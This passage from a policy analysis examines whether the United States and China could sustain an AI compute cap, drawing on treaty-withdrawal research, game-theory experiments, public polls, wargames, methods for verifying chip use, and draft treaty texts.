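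Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2025) argue in *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States* that a state that leaves an international organisation can lose the trust of market analysts as well as other governments. Helfer thinks the loss depends on the circumstances. A state that rarely leaves treaties and can point to an unforeseen change should lose little. A state should lose much more if it leaves after its partners have met their obligations but before it has met its own. A country that used a rival's pause to improve its algorithms and then left would be close to this second case.

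### Whether the cost could deter a state that expects to win

A simple calculation suggests that a reputational cost of the size Schmidt measured would not keep a state in an AI limit if it expected a decisive advantage from leaving. Let *R* be the value to a state of all the treaty cooperation it expects from its fellow members over seven years, *G* the value of a decisive lead in AI, and *p* the chance that leaving produces that lead. If every lost ratification matters equally, the state gains by leaving when

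*p* > 0.079 × *R* / *G*

If the lead is worth as much as all that cooperation, about an 8% chance of gaining it is enough to justify leaving. If the lead is worth ten times as much, a 0.8% chance is enough, or about 4% if the reputational damage is five times Schmidt's estimate. A state that left because it feared its rival was about to win would reason similarly.

Schmidt's average could understate the effect of leaving an AI limit. The effect was larger when a major power left and when the treaty had at least 20 members. Leaving a security or economic treaty also damaged cooperation on other subjects more than leaving an environmental or human rights treaty did. But almost all the exits in that group were from economic treaties, and the nine from security treaties are too few to show how states would react to the end of an agreement they thought their survival depended on. The data also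 leave out states that stopped complying without announcing an exit, and stopping that way might provoke more anger than leaving openly.

The number of members could matter more than the average. In a cap between the United States and China alone, the only other member would be a rival whose goodwill the departing country might already have given up on. If Schmidt's finding holds for such a treaty, American allies outside it would not reduce their cooperation with the United States after it left. If those allies joined, they would have a direct stake in the agreement, and the United States would lose more by leaving. That might deter a president who wanted to leave for modest gains or to please supporters at home, though probably not one who believed that leaving would win the AI race.

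## What experiments, surveys and wargames show

In an experiment, researchers can change one condition at a time, such as how easy a rival is to monitor or how large the prize is, and see how people respond. Counts of past withdrawals cannot show whether a state would have stayed if one of these conditions had been different.

### Repeated games in the laboratory

In a typical experiment, a computer pairs students anonymously to play the prisoner's dilemma for small sums. After each round it ends the game with a fixed probability, so nobody knows which round will be the last. The chance of another round corresponds to the discount factor in the earlier model of a compute cap.

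*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2018) pooled data from many of these experiments. Players cooperated more when cooperation could last in theory, but often most still defected. Cooperation became common only when it was worth trying even for a player who seriously doubted that the other would cooperate.

The payoffs used earlier for a cap (3 each for keeping it, 5 for breaking it alone) show how much those doubts matter. Suppose each country either breaks the cap from the start or keeps it until it detects a violation by the other, which takes one round. Cooperation is possible in theory once the chance of another round reaches 50%, but at exactly 50% each country would have to be certain that the other would cooperate. If the chance of another round were 60%, each would need to be only 50% sure of the other's cooperation, and if it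 were 75%, only 20% sure.

*Facing the Grim Truth* describes an experiment that removed this uncertainty by giving people a robot opponent, which cooperated until they defected and then never cooperated again. When there was a 10% chance of another round, 9.5% of first moves were cooperative, compared with 76% when the chance was 70%. Cooperation rose much more steeply than it does between two people, so a higher chance of another round seems to help most when each player knows how the other will respond. A compute cap that specified the response to a breach might get some of this benefit, if both governments believed the response would be carried out.

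A cap with a published end date is closer to a game with a known last round, where theory predicts that nobody cooperates. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) combined earlier data with a new experiment and confirmed that people do cooperate in such games. As they repeated the game, players who had established cooperation gradually began to defect in earlier rounds. Washington and Beijing would probably play this game only once, so the inexperienced players may be the better comparison, although the two governments' advisers would know the theory.

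Players in the simplest games see exactly what the other player did, but inspectors of a compute cap could not promise states that certainty. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) had a computer sometimes reverse a player's choice, so the other player could not tell a deliberate defection from an accident. When the rewards for cooperation were generous, people cooperated in about 80% of moves if the computer reversed one choice in 16, much as they did with no errors, and in about 60% if it reversed one in eight. Successful players tended to overlook a first defection, and many went back to cooperating after punishing one.

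That is very different from the model in which a country abandons the cap for good at the first breach. Under that rule, if each side had a one-in-eight chance of appearing to cheat in each round, an agreement would have only a 26% chance of surviving five rounds, even if nobody cheated.

Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2019), in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, introduced errors into what players saw of each other's moves rather than into the moves themselves. In one version, each player got a private, unreliable signal of the other's move, rather like an intelligence report. People still cooperated, again by being more lenient.

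A player who overlooks one defection in these games loses only a little money and can retaliate at full strength in the next round. The results are therefore encouraging for a cap whose breaches do limited damage, but they provide very little evidence about one where a single breach could decide the contest. In a separate laboratory test of reassurance between distrustful players, people cooperated less often than the model predicted, and whether reassurance worked depended heavily on how much they trusted each other at the start.

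### Imagining the rival's point of view

Diplomats often advise each side of a dispute to consider how it looks to the other. The advice is meant to address the security dilemma, in which one state arms to defend itself, its rival sees this as a threat and arms too, and neither notices how its own behaviour looks from outside. On this reasoning, Americans and Chinese who imagined each other's fears should become more willing to show restraint.

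In *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (2024), Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek ran a survey experiment on members of the public in the United States and China. They found the pattern of thinking that the security dilemma assumes, most strongly among Chinese respondents. Taking the rival's perspective changed which policies people preferred, but often towards escalation. This may be because people bring their existing beliefs about the rival to the exercise. An American who already believes that Beijing is hostile, for example, may try to see a compute cap from Beijing's side and imagine a plan to cheat.

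In *Perceiving a Competitor*, a review of the psychology for the US Army War College, Abbe (2026) likewise warns that the exercise can backfire when people already feel threatened. She recommends that officials look for evidence of what the other side thinks instead of imagining it. She also finds that Chinese observers view American intentions more negatively than Americans view Chinese ones, although American views may be becoming as negative.

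*Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes* reports a more hopeful result. Researchers asked Americans to take the perspective of the leader of India or China, and then asked whether the United States should accept treaty requirements to cut carbon emissions or to stop developing and producing tactical nuclear weapons. Many people's views barely changed, but independents and moderate Republicans became considerably more supportive of the treaty. Empathy may have been easier here because India is not an American military rival and cutting emissions threatens nobody's security. Still, moderate Republicans are roughly the voters a president would need to win over for an AI treaty.

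In *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, Bell and Quek (2025) tested other ways to reassure people, using parallel experiments in the two countries in early 2020 and mid-2023. They prompted people to think about the difference between offensive and defensive forces, economic interdependence, nuclear weapons, or the fact that the rival faces the same dilemma. None of these prompts easily reduced the sense of threat. The nuclear weapons result is some evidence against Powell's argument that states should worry less about a rival's gains when war would be ruinous, at least if leaders reason as the public does. But the experiments are a weak test of whether years of inspections could reduce the sense of threat, because participants only read a few lines of text in a questionnaire.

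Survey experiments on trade, run in parallel in the United States and China, support the idea that citizens of a declining power object more to unequal gains than citizens of a rising one. If the same is true of AI, the American public would resist a cap that let China narrow the gap more than the Chinese public would resist a cap that kept the gap.

### American polls on slowing AI

No widely reported poll from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked Americans whether they would support a slowdown that China refused to join. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes the nearest equivalent, a Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters in April 2026. Most respondents preferred stricter rules even when told that this could cede the lead to China. However, they may well have been thinking of safety tests and data protection, which would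 be far less burdensome than a cap on computing power.

*AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports a 2018 survey with a question that came closer to the terms of a real agreement. It asked Americans whether the United States should make a serious effort to work with China to prevent an AI arms race, "even if doing so requires giving up some of the U ...". On average, they weakly agreed. They also weakly agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI, and the answers to the two questions were almost unrelated (correlation of −0.05).

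More recent polls differ in whether they mention a rival. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* covers a question about a bill in Congress, apparently asked without mentioning China. Gallup asked about safety rules, "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly". Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* asked about caution versus staying ahead of countries like China. In an older poll, America's New Majority Project asked people a question, told them to consider China becoming the world leader in AI, and then asked it again.

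| Poll | What the question said about rivals | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Nothing reported | 68% for pausing advanced AI and banning superintelligence, 25% against |
| Gallup | Nothing, only that AI would develop more slowly | 80% for keeping safety rules, 9% for speed |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Speed would keep the US ahead | About 80% for caution, 20% for speed |
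| America's New Majority Project | China might come to lead | 50% for limits, 33% for the fastest development |

The last row is the most informative, because the same people answered twice. Thinking about China raised support for the fastest possible development from 19% to 33%, still a minority. Only 4% of respondents in that poll had a great deal of trust that the Chinese Communist Party would comply with an agreement, so it would be hard to win voters' support for a cap without inspections.

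Support also depends on the alternative. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) polled 1,007 likely voters on a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's. They preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. The institute campaigns on AI risk, but this result does not help the case for a pause. A government could refuse a compute cap, pass some safety standards and still satisfy most of the voters who say they want AI to slow down.

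Americans also want things that would be hard to achieve together. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a September poll of 2,051 adults, found that people want to slow AI down without stopping it, yet most think the United States must develop it faster than China. Amodei's position is similar and has the same difficulty. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported that 64% thought development was too fast and just under half called competing with China highly important. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that more Americans think China is ahead in AI than think the United States is, so many voters may not believe the United States has the lead that Trump wants to protect.

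Voters are much more divided over coordinating with other countries than over safety. In *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, Balara (2026) reports that 51% of voters wanted to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and 49% wanted the United States to act independently. Six in ten Democrats chose coordination, while six in ten Republicans chose independence. A Republican president who rejects an international limit is therefore closer to his own voters on this question than on the speed of AI development.

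### Chinese opinion

The best Chinese evidence on a pause comes from a 2024 survey of 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities. Researchers asked them about the six-month pause proposed in an open letter the year before. The students were less supportive than Americans, according to the Jamestown Foundation, which puts American support at between 51% and 61% in comparable polls. Yet 85% of the students wanted their government to regulate AI. Graduates of these two universities fill many senior posts in China, so the students' views may matter more than the average citizen's. But the students were judging a proposal that had already failed, not a deal with the United States.

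The Chinese public seems far more optimistic about AI than the American public. Asterisk, an American magazine, cites Stanford University figures showing that more than 85% of Chinese respondents see AI as more beneficial than harmful, against fewer than 45% in the United States. It warns that optimism can be hard to distinguish from fear of being left behind in a population that remembers the mass layoffs of the 1990s. Lawfare reports that the Chinese government censors articles that question its AI policy, so people rarely see arguments against it.

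A survey of 2,506 mainland Chinese adults concluded that the public was "ready to deal but not back down" (from The Star's *Mainland Chinese see Taiwan positively, won’t retreat from US trade war* (2026)). The survey covered US-China relations in general. If the attitude carries over to AI, Chinese leaders would have room to accept an equal limit but would find it awkward to accept one that looked like a concession to American pressure.

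### Wargames on advanced AI

Unlike questionnaires, wargames let people negotiate, deceive and change their minds over several hours. The best-documented wargame on AI is Intelligence Rising, which dates from 2018. Teams play governments and AI companies, and choose how to invest and whether to cooperate as the technology advances.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on 43 games over four years, mainly through structured interviews with the game's three senior facilitators. Players often negotiated international agreements on AI but had trouble making them robust. Races between teams were destabilising, companies' interests diverged from those of their governments, and sudden crises could change the course of a game. Cybersecurity also mattered a great deal, because a team that can steal a rival's work has less need to race openly.

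The game is weak evidence that states will sign an AI limit and then struggle to keep it. Its designers intended it partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risk, and its rules make advanced AI dangerous, so players start from a belief that Trump rejects. Players also know that the game is about AI risk and that the people running it worry about that risk, which may make a treaty look like the expected answer. Accounts from three facilitators help identify how agreements can fail, but they are much less useful for estimating how often they do.

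*AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario of a race between the United States and China, has a similar limitation. It drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, which helped the project work out what each side might do next, but the players were acting under the project's assumptions about how fast AI would improve.

### How well the participants stand in for leaders

Kertzer compared 162 experimental treatments that researchers had given to both political elites and members of the public, and found that political scientists overstate the differences in how the two groups make decisions. This supports using experiments on ordinary people to predict the direction of an effect among officials, such as more cooperation when they expect a longer game, but not the percentages, which depend on the payoffs and on how much the participants care about them.

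Leaders also decide with advisers, but deciding in a group does not seem to make people less hawkish. In three large experiments, Kertzer and colleagues found that groups were just as prone as individuals to biases such as valuing a proposal less because the other side had made it. In another experiment, groups began with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did and revised them less in response to new information. A cabinet that decided early that China was cheating might be slow to accept an inspector's finding that it was not.

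The choice of advisers also matters. A study of 2,685 discussions between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988 found that conflict became more likely as hawks dominated the debate, whatever the president's own leanings. Experiments on students cannot capture this effect, because researchers do not select students for their views on China, as a president might select advisers.

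Officials also face pressures that survey respondents do not. For *Under Pressure*, Cerny and Truex (2024) surveyed nearly 500 American foreign policy professionals about China and interviewed more than 50. Opinions varied, but many participants described groupthink or "hawkflation", and about a quarter of those surveyed had noticed professional pressure. In seven pairs of surveys between 2004 and 2024, American foreign policy elites thought the public was more isolationist than it was. An official might therefore advise against a limit on AI partly because they overestimate the voter backlash.

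## Whether cheating on a compute cap could be detected in time

In most of those experiments, players learned what their opponent had done, though the information was sometimes wrong. Two governments that agreed to a compute cap would have to find out for themselves whether the other was complying, and each would have to decide how closely the other could inspect it.

### Why states fear inspectors

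Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that fear of secret cheating only partly explains why states so rarely limit their weapons. A state could always let its rival in to check, but this is itself dangerous, because an inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles also learns things that would help someone attack it. A deal therefore needs enough inspection to catch cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state could profit by attacking the other. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions.

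In their model, one state might arm in secret while the other watches. Leaving aside the discounting of future payoffs, a deal without inspectors can hold if

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

Here *λ* is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and *τ* is the chance that the watcher notices an effort that has not yet succeeded. *S* is what the deal is worth to the two states together, *G* is what the cheating state gains by succeeding instead of being punished, and *k* is the cost of trying. If *λ* is 10%, *S* is 8, *G* is 40 and *k* is 0.5, the watcher must notice at least 37.5% of attempts. If its spies and satellites notice only 20%, the deal needs inspectors, whose findings may improve the watcher's prospects in a war.

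Coe and Vaynman argue that after the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it expected the United States to use the findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. The inspections therefore never reassured other governments, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its weaknesses, while France would not trust general arms limits without them. The naval treaties of that period avoided this problem because spies could count battleships.

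The severity of the problem depends partly on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compared 24 military technologies by how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses and how widely armed forces and the economy use them. The same plant can enrich uranium for reactors or for bombs, so only inspectors can tell which it is doing. But nuclear plants are few and isolated, and inspectors who visit them learn little about the rest of a country's forces.

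Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for the worst combination, a technology that is in use everywhere and whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. Of the five technologies they place there, only biotechnology has an arms control treaty, and the treaty's verification is badly flawed. The United States and the Soviet Union failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to agree on limits for anti-satellite weapons. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and the Americans would not accept the inspections needed to tell the difference.

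They expect AI to fall into the dead zone too, and suggest that governments regulate how states use AI instead of what they possess. A compute cap avoids part of this difficulty because it counts a bank's computation the same way as an air force's, so inspectors would not have to separate military AI from civilian AI. However, they would have to separate training from inference (running a finished model for its users), and the two often use the same chips.

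The cap does not limit how much inspectors could learn, which is the other part of the difficulty. A data centre may hold a model's weights (its trained parameters), and anyone who copied them would have the model without paying to train it. It may also hold training methods, customers' data and military work. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think that governments could come to guard the code and weights as closely as the locations of nuclear weapons. They advise against putting AI data centres inside sensitive military sites because that would make verification much harder. Even a list of sites could help a rival choose targets, as the Soviet Union may have feared about its atomic plants in 1946.

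Governments can sometimes make a technology easier to inspect. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree to freeze long-range missiles, partly because missiles and space rockets looked alike and used the same launch sites. By the early 1970s only the missiles were in silos, so the first limits on missiles needed no inspectors. States could similarly make AI chips easier to inspect by moving them into declared buildings that hold nothing else. Chips that could run models but not train them would help even more, though Scher and Thiergart think these would take at least two years to develop and might be impossible.

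### How quickly a hidden site could pass the cap

Suppose a chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, about as many as an H100, and that a training run makes use of 40% of this. It then delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, and the time a site needs to reach a cap is

time in seconds = cap ÷ (number of chips × 4 × 10¹⁴)

At this rate, 10,000 chips pass a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 2.9 days. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares draft agreements that would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, so the table also shows a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP.

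| Hidden chips | Approximate power | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | 7 hours | 9.5 months |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | 2.9 days | 7.9 years |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | 29 days | 79 years |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | 9.5 months | 790 years |

The higher cap is far easier to verify, because only an enormous site could break it within a year, while a much smaller secret site could break a strict cap. But the higher cap would allow training runs nearly 50 times the size of GPT-4's, which would defeat the purpose for people who think such models are already dangerous.

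Inspectors could not rely on catching a three-day training run while it was happening. They could not wait for the finished model either, because a government that cheated could keep it secret and use it for research or cyberattacks. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, also point out that a dishonest developer might recognise a test of its public products and fake the answers. Chips and buildings are more practical to track because they exist before and after the run. If a state can account for all of its chips' working hours, it has none left for secret training.

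A state that broke the cap would also need time to win the race. In Gan's main example, an agreement remains worth its monitoring costs as long as the leader has at least 6.9 months to respond to a secret advance. In that time, 10,000 hidden chips could do about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than three times the estimated training compute for GPT-4. With 100,000 chips, that would take three weeks. Inspectors might therefore have months to find a small site but only weeks to find a large one, though large sites are easier to find.

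### Finding chips and sites

No single method covers everything an inspector would need to know.

| Method | What it can catch | How soon | Readiness in 2026 | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Nothing alone, but they give inspectors claims to check | On joining | Ready | Location and size of AI sites |
| Chip registry | New chips that go missing | At the next count | Mostly ready | Who owns the chips and where they are |
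| Satellites and power records | Large undeclared sites | Sometimes during construction | Ready for sites above about 10 megawatts | Very little |
| Inspections and cameras | Moved, added or altered chips | Hours to weeks | Ready | Buildings and equipment |
| Checks on chip use | Banned training at known sites | Seconds to days | Mostly at the laboratory stage | Possibly models, code and customers' data |
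| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects anywhere | Unpredictable | Ready, but of uncertain effect | Whatever employees know |

New chips are the easiest to track because few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines, three firms make the necessary memory, and Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a declared data centre. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that governments could set up a chip registry within a year if they wanted to. Chips that report their own location, by answering signals from servers at known places, would take two to four years. They would reveal only roughly where a chip was, and a state with physical access to its chips might be able to falsify the answers.

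Satellites could help find sites that a state had not declared, and using them requires nobody's permission. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a program that looked for data centres in satellite images. It recognised every one in its sample above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but missed all four smaller ones. Large sites need cooling towers or big water-cooled chillers, which look odd on a fairly small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same sort of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 chips fits in a shipping container.

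A steady load of 10 megawatts stands out in electricity records, but it could belong to a factory, a cryptocurrency mine or one of several hundred ordinary data centres rather than to one that breaches the cap. The utility would also have to share its records, and a Chinese utility is unlikely to share them with the United States without an agreement.

The 10-megawatt detection limit applies to sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a determined state might conceal between 10,000 and 100,000 chips, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They admit that the 10-megawatt limit comes from a single analysis of public images, and intelligence agencies may do better. IFP, a Washington technology policy think tank, recommended in August 2026 that American agencies learn to track foreign computing power as they already track nuclear material.

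At declared sites, inspectors could count the chips and check a random sample of serial numbers, while cameras and guarded exits would show whether anyone moved chips between visits. This would expose fairly little sensitive information, because a camera pointed at the chips does not reveal the code running on them. For undeclared sites, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests copying the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any facility, with no right of refusal. No member has ever used that power, so it is a weak precedent for China and the United States inspecting each other's laboratories.

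### Checking what known chips are doing

Switching chips off and checking that they stay off is the surest way to show that nobody is training on them. It is also the most expensive, because the same chips could be serving customers, so researchers have looked for ways to allow inference while ruling out large training runs.

Scher and Thiergart favour dividing chips into small groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to the outside. A slow connection can carry the text that users send and receive, but not the data that thousands of chips exchange when they train a model together. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code. On the earlier assumptions, 128 chips working alone would take more than seven months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. However, slow connections might also block permitted work with images or video, and new training methods that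 need less communication might get around the restriction.

A more thorough check is to rerun part of the declared work in a data centre both sides trust and see whether the results match. This could confirm exactly what the chips did. But the operator would have to let its code into that data centre, and the two governments would have to agree that the data centre's hardware contained no hidden weaknesses. Scher and Thiergart think that might take years of joint work.

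Sensors outside the chip would expose much less. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip. Software was trained on the current drawn when the chip was idle or doing inference, and raised an alarm at any other pattern. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

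That result is impressive for a single chip, but if every chip in a site of 10,000 had its own sensor and the same false alarm rate, inspectors would receive more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. The model in the test was tiny by commercial standards, and Kimpson did not test an operator who kept adjusting its methods to fool the detector. The software also depended on a clean recording of permitted work. Constant alarms made it obvious when the recording left out some of that work, but if the recording included training, the monitor could miss later training without any sign that something was wrong.

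Kimpson also describes two other studies from 2026 whose software learned from labelled examples of both training and permitted work. The two systems identified training with 97% and 98% accuracy, but detection fell as low as 43% when training was disguised in some unfamiliar ways. Adding another test raised detection by one of the systems back to at least 98%. These results suggest that the sensors can work, but that inspectors and cheats would have to keep responding to each other's improvements.

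One meter for a whole building would be simpler than a sensor for every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models this approach but assumes that the equipment between the chips and the meter passes the power signal through unchanged. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all the traffic that enters or leaves a data centre and letting the inspecting side check it without reading the contents. This would make the results of secret training harder to remove from the building, but would not directly prevent the training.

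In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that in less than two years engineers could design and test a guard processor, which would be sealed beside each AI chip to monitor or restrict its work. By August 2026, IFP still considered none of these technologies mature and estimated that barely 50 people worldwide were working on them. With so few people trying, the delay is weak evidence that the methods can't work. A test cluster might cost tens of millions of dollars, which is very little for either government.

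IFP thinks that, for now, a reliable international agreement would probably need large-scale inspections or data centre shutdowns. This is awkward for advocates of pacing, because without better technology a slowdown might have to be a pause. It also raises Coe and Vaynman's problem again, since most of the methods ready for use at known sites require letting a rival in or stopping work.

### Whistleblowers and interviews

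A secret project needs staff, who could reveal it. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews simple enough to use now, but cannot say how well they would work. That depends on how many people know about the cheating, how loyal they are and how well they lie.

Scher suggests rewards modelled on an American programme for reporting financial crime, which gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An engineer who exposed a secret government project would risk far worse than dismissal, so Scher also suggests asylum for the engineer's whole family. The United States could offer asylum more easily than China could persuade Americans to accept it. Lie detectors would add little, because scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening.

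Interviews would be more useful if the list of people to question were short. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of researchers could matter to advanced AI development. The list would become less useful if AI systems took over most of the research, because a government could copy a system and run it in secret without recruiting anyone.

Weak detection methods can be useful in combination. In Gan's main example, deterring cheating requires a 32% chance of timely detection, which three independent methods with a 12% chance each would provide. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification for this reason. Two use devices attached to chips, one uses features built into them, and three rely on employees or intelligence agencies. They found a plausible answer to every obstacle they identified, but expect that states could get round the technical layers until researchers have made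 much more progress. The methods also might not be fully independent, because a government that could hide a data centre might also be good at keeping its staff quiet.

### Old chips, better algorithms and small experiments

Tracking new chips does nothing about those that companies have already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Epoch could trace 15.7 million of them to a company. It had searched only for large sites, and had found the buildings that held only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that a more thorough search would still miss about a million chips. If a cheater had 1% of those, or 10,000 chips, it could pass the 10²⁴ cap in three days.

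Governments would have to begin an agreement by counting a huge number of existing chips, and they would probably never be quite sure that the count was complete. Owners could be missing from the records for innocent reasons, such as resale. The uncertainty should shrink as old chips wear out, but it would be greatest at the start, when the two sides had the least experience of each other's compliance.

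Better algorithms would make hidden chips more useful. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by about two-thirds each year. After two years, 1,000 hidden chips could therefore do 29 days' worth of their earlier work in about three days. A site with 1,000 chips draws only a megawatt, so satellites would probably miss it. The parties could lower the cap to compensate, but each reduction would bring more and smaller sites under inspection.

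Scher and Thiergart also warn that developers are learning to train one model across many distant sites, so inspectors who looked only for giant data centres could miss several smaller ones used together. They therefore prefer to track chips from the factory and treat the search for secret buildings as a backup.

Research is even harder to police than training. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. According to Scher, about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100s or about 10²¹ FLOP to develop. Eight H100s could do that much computation in under four days, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small.

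However, ideas that work in small experiments often fail in larger ones. Researchers eventually need more chips to learn which ideas are worth using, and that makes them easier to detect. Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance with a ban on research, including resident auditors and software that reviews a laboratory's code. He guesses that a ban would cut research effort to between 1% and 10% of its former level, but legal penalties would hardly deter a government that was secretly breaking its own ban.

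With intrusive inspections, each side could probably detect a large training run at a declared site soon enough to respond. It would have a fair chance of finding a secret site with tens of thousands of chips before that site determined the outcome of the race, but a poor chance of finding one with a thousand chips. It could not expect to find a small group working on better algorithms. How much the smaller violations matter depends on how quickly algorithms improve, which neither government can be sure of.

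### What verification can do about each motive

Verification would help most if both governments wanted the cap but each feared the other was breaking it. In the first stag hunt above, each side needed to be at least 50% confident that the other would comply, and regular chip counts could keep its confidence above that level. But unexplained alarms could push it below 50%, so a sensitive detector might do harm unless the two sides had a way to investigate false alarms.

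Inspections would do much less to restrain a government that wanted to win the AI race. Good inspections might deter it from cheating in secret, but they would also make open withdrawal more attractive. Inspectors could at least report that the government was moving chips or turning them on, which would give the other side some warning.

Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides in nuclear talks must be open to a deal in principle before enforcement matters. Even perfect sensors would not address Trump's reasons for refusing to slow down. They would remove one excuse for not negotiating, which might help a later president who took the danger more seriously.

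Inspections also can't resolve a complaint about the ratio between states' limits. Japan left the naval treaties because it objected to its lower ratio, not because it couldn't count American battleships, and an accurate count of chips might only make a lower rank more humiliating. Verification could still help with a compromise like the heavy-cruiser deal of 1930, because the lagging state could check that the leading state was leaving part of its higher limit unused.

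Chip tracking would only partly ease fears about countries outside the agreement. It could show whether such a country was buying large numbers of chips, because most chips come from the same few factories. It would be less useful against a country that built its own chip factories or found a much more efficient way to train models.

A political crisis could end inspections, as the war in Ukraine ended those under New START. Old records would still show roughly how many chips each country had, but not how they were being used.

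## How draft agreements try to keep states in

A treaty's text can affect how quickly a state may leave during a crisis over Taiwan and what it loses by leaving, though it cannot prevent the crisis. No government has published a draft agreement to limit AI. The existing proposals come from researchers, campaigners and one chief executive, and they differ most over how hard it should be to leave.

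### The draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The most complete draft is the November 2025 text by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that opposes building superintelligence until it is safe. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and limits further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP. Without the second limit, people could keep improving the 50 to 100 models that had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, many of which anyone can download.

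The United States and China would be the only initial members of the agreement's Executive Council. The council could act only if both agreed, and each could veto decisions by the technical staff. This addresses a great power's fear that other countries would outvote it. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, had a council of 15 countries that decided most questions by majority.

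The vetoes given to China and the United States weaken the newer draft's inspections. A short-notice inspection of a suspected secret site needs the agreement of the whole council, so either country could block an inspection of itself. The earlier version required only a majority. The vetoes also weaken the draft's response to new technology. The head of the technical staff could lower the caps immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries approved it. If one of them had just learned to train leading models on far less compute, it could refuse and keep its advantage.

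The agreement would have no end date. A member could leave on 12 months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. The United States used the same kind of clause to leave the ABM Treaty. During those 12 months, the departing state would have to let the others remove or permanently disable its large clusters of AI chips and its chipmaking equipment. The withdrawal article on If Anyone Builds It has the same terms. If the state later worked towards superintelligence anyway, members could take "protective actions" against it, ranging from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centres, normally after sanctions and other pressure had failed.

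Requiring a state to hand over its chips in return for a lawful exit would discourage it from leaving to try to win the AI race, since it would lose the means to compete. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such terms go beyond what they could readily find in earlier treaties. The terms would probably work better on small states than on the United States and China, the two that matter most. A government that believes its supreme interests are in danger is unlikely to give up its chips, and either of these two would have a strong reason to suspend the agreement or cheat instead.

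### Finke's five-year agreement

Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have agreed on a compute cap, that some weaker countries have stayed out, and that nobody can switch off anyone else's chips. His agreement would last five years. In that time a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. These conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and damage to society. If the members could not agree on the conditions by the end of the fifth year, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. A member could leave earlier on four months' notice if extraordinary events had occurred.

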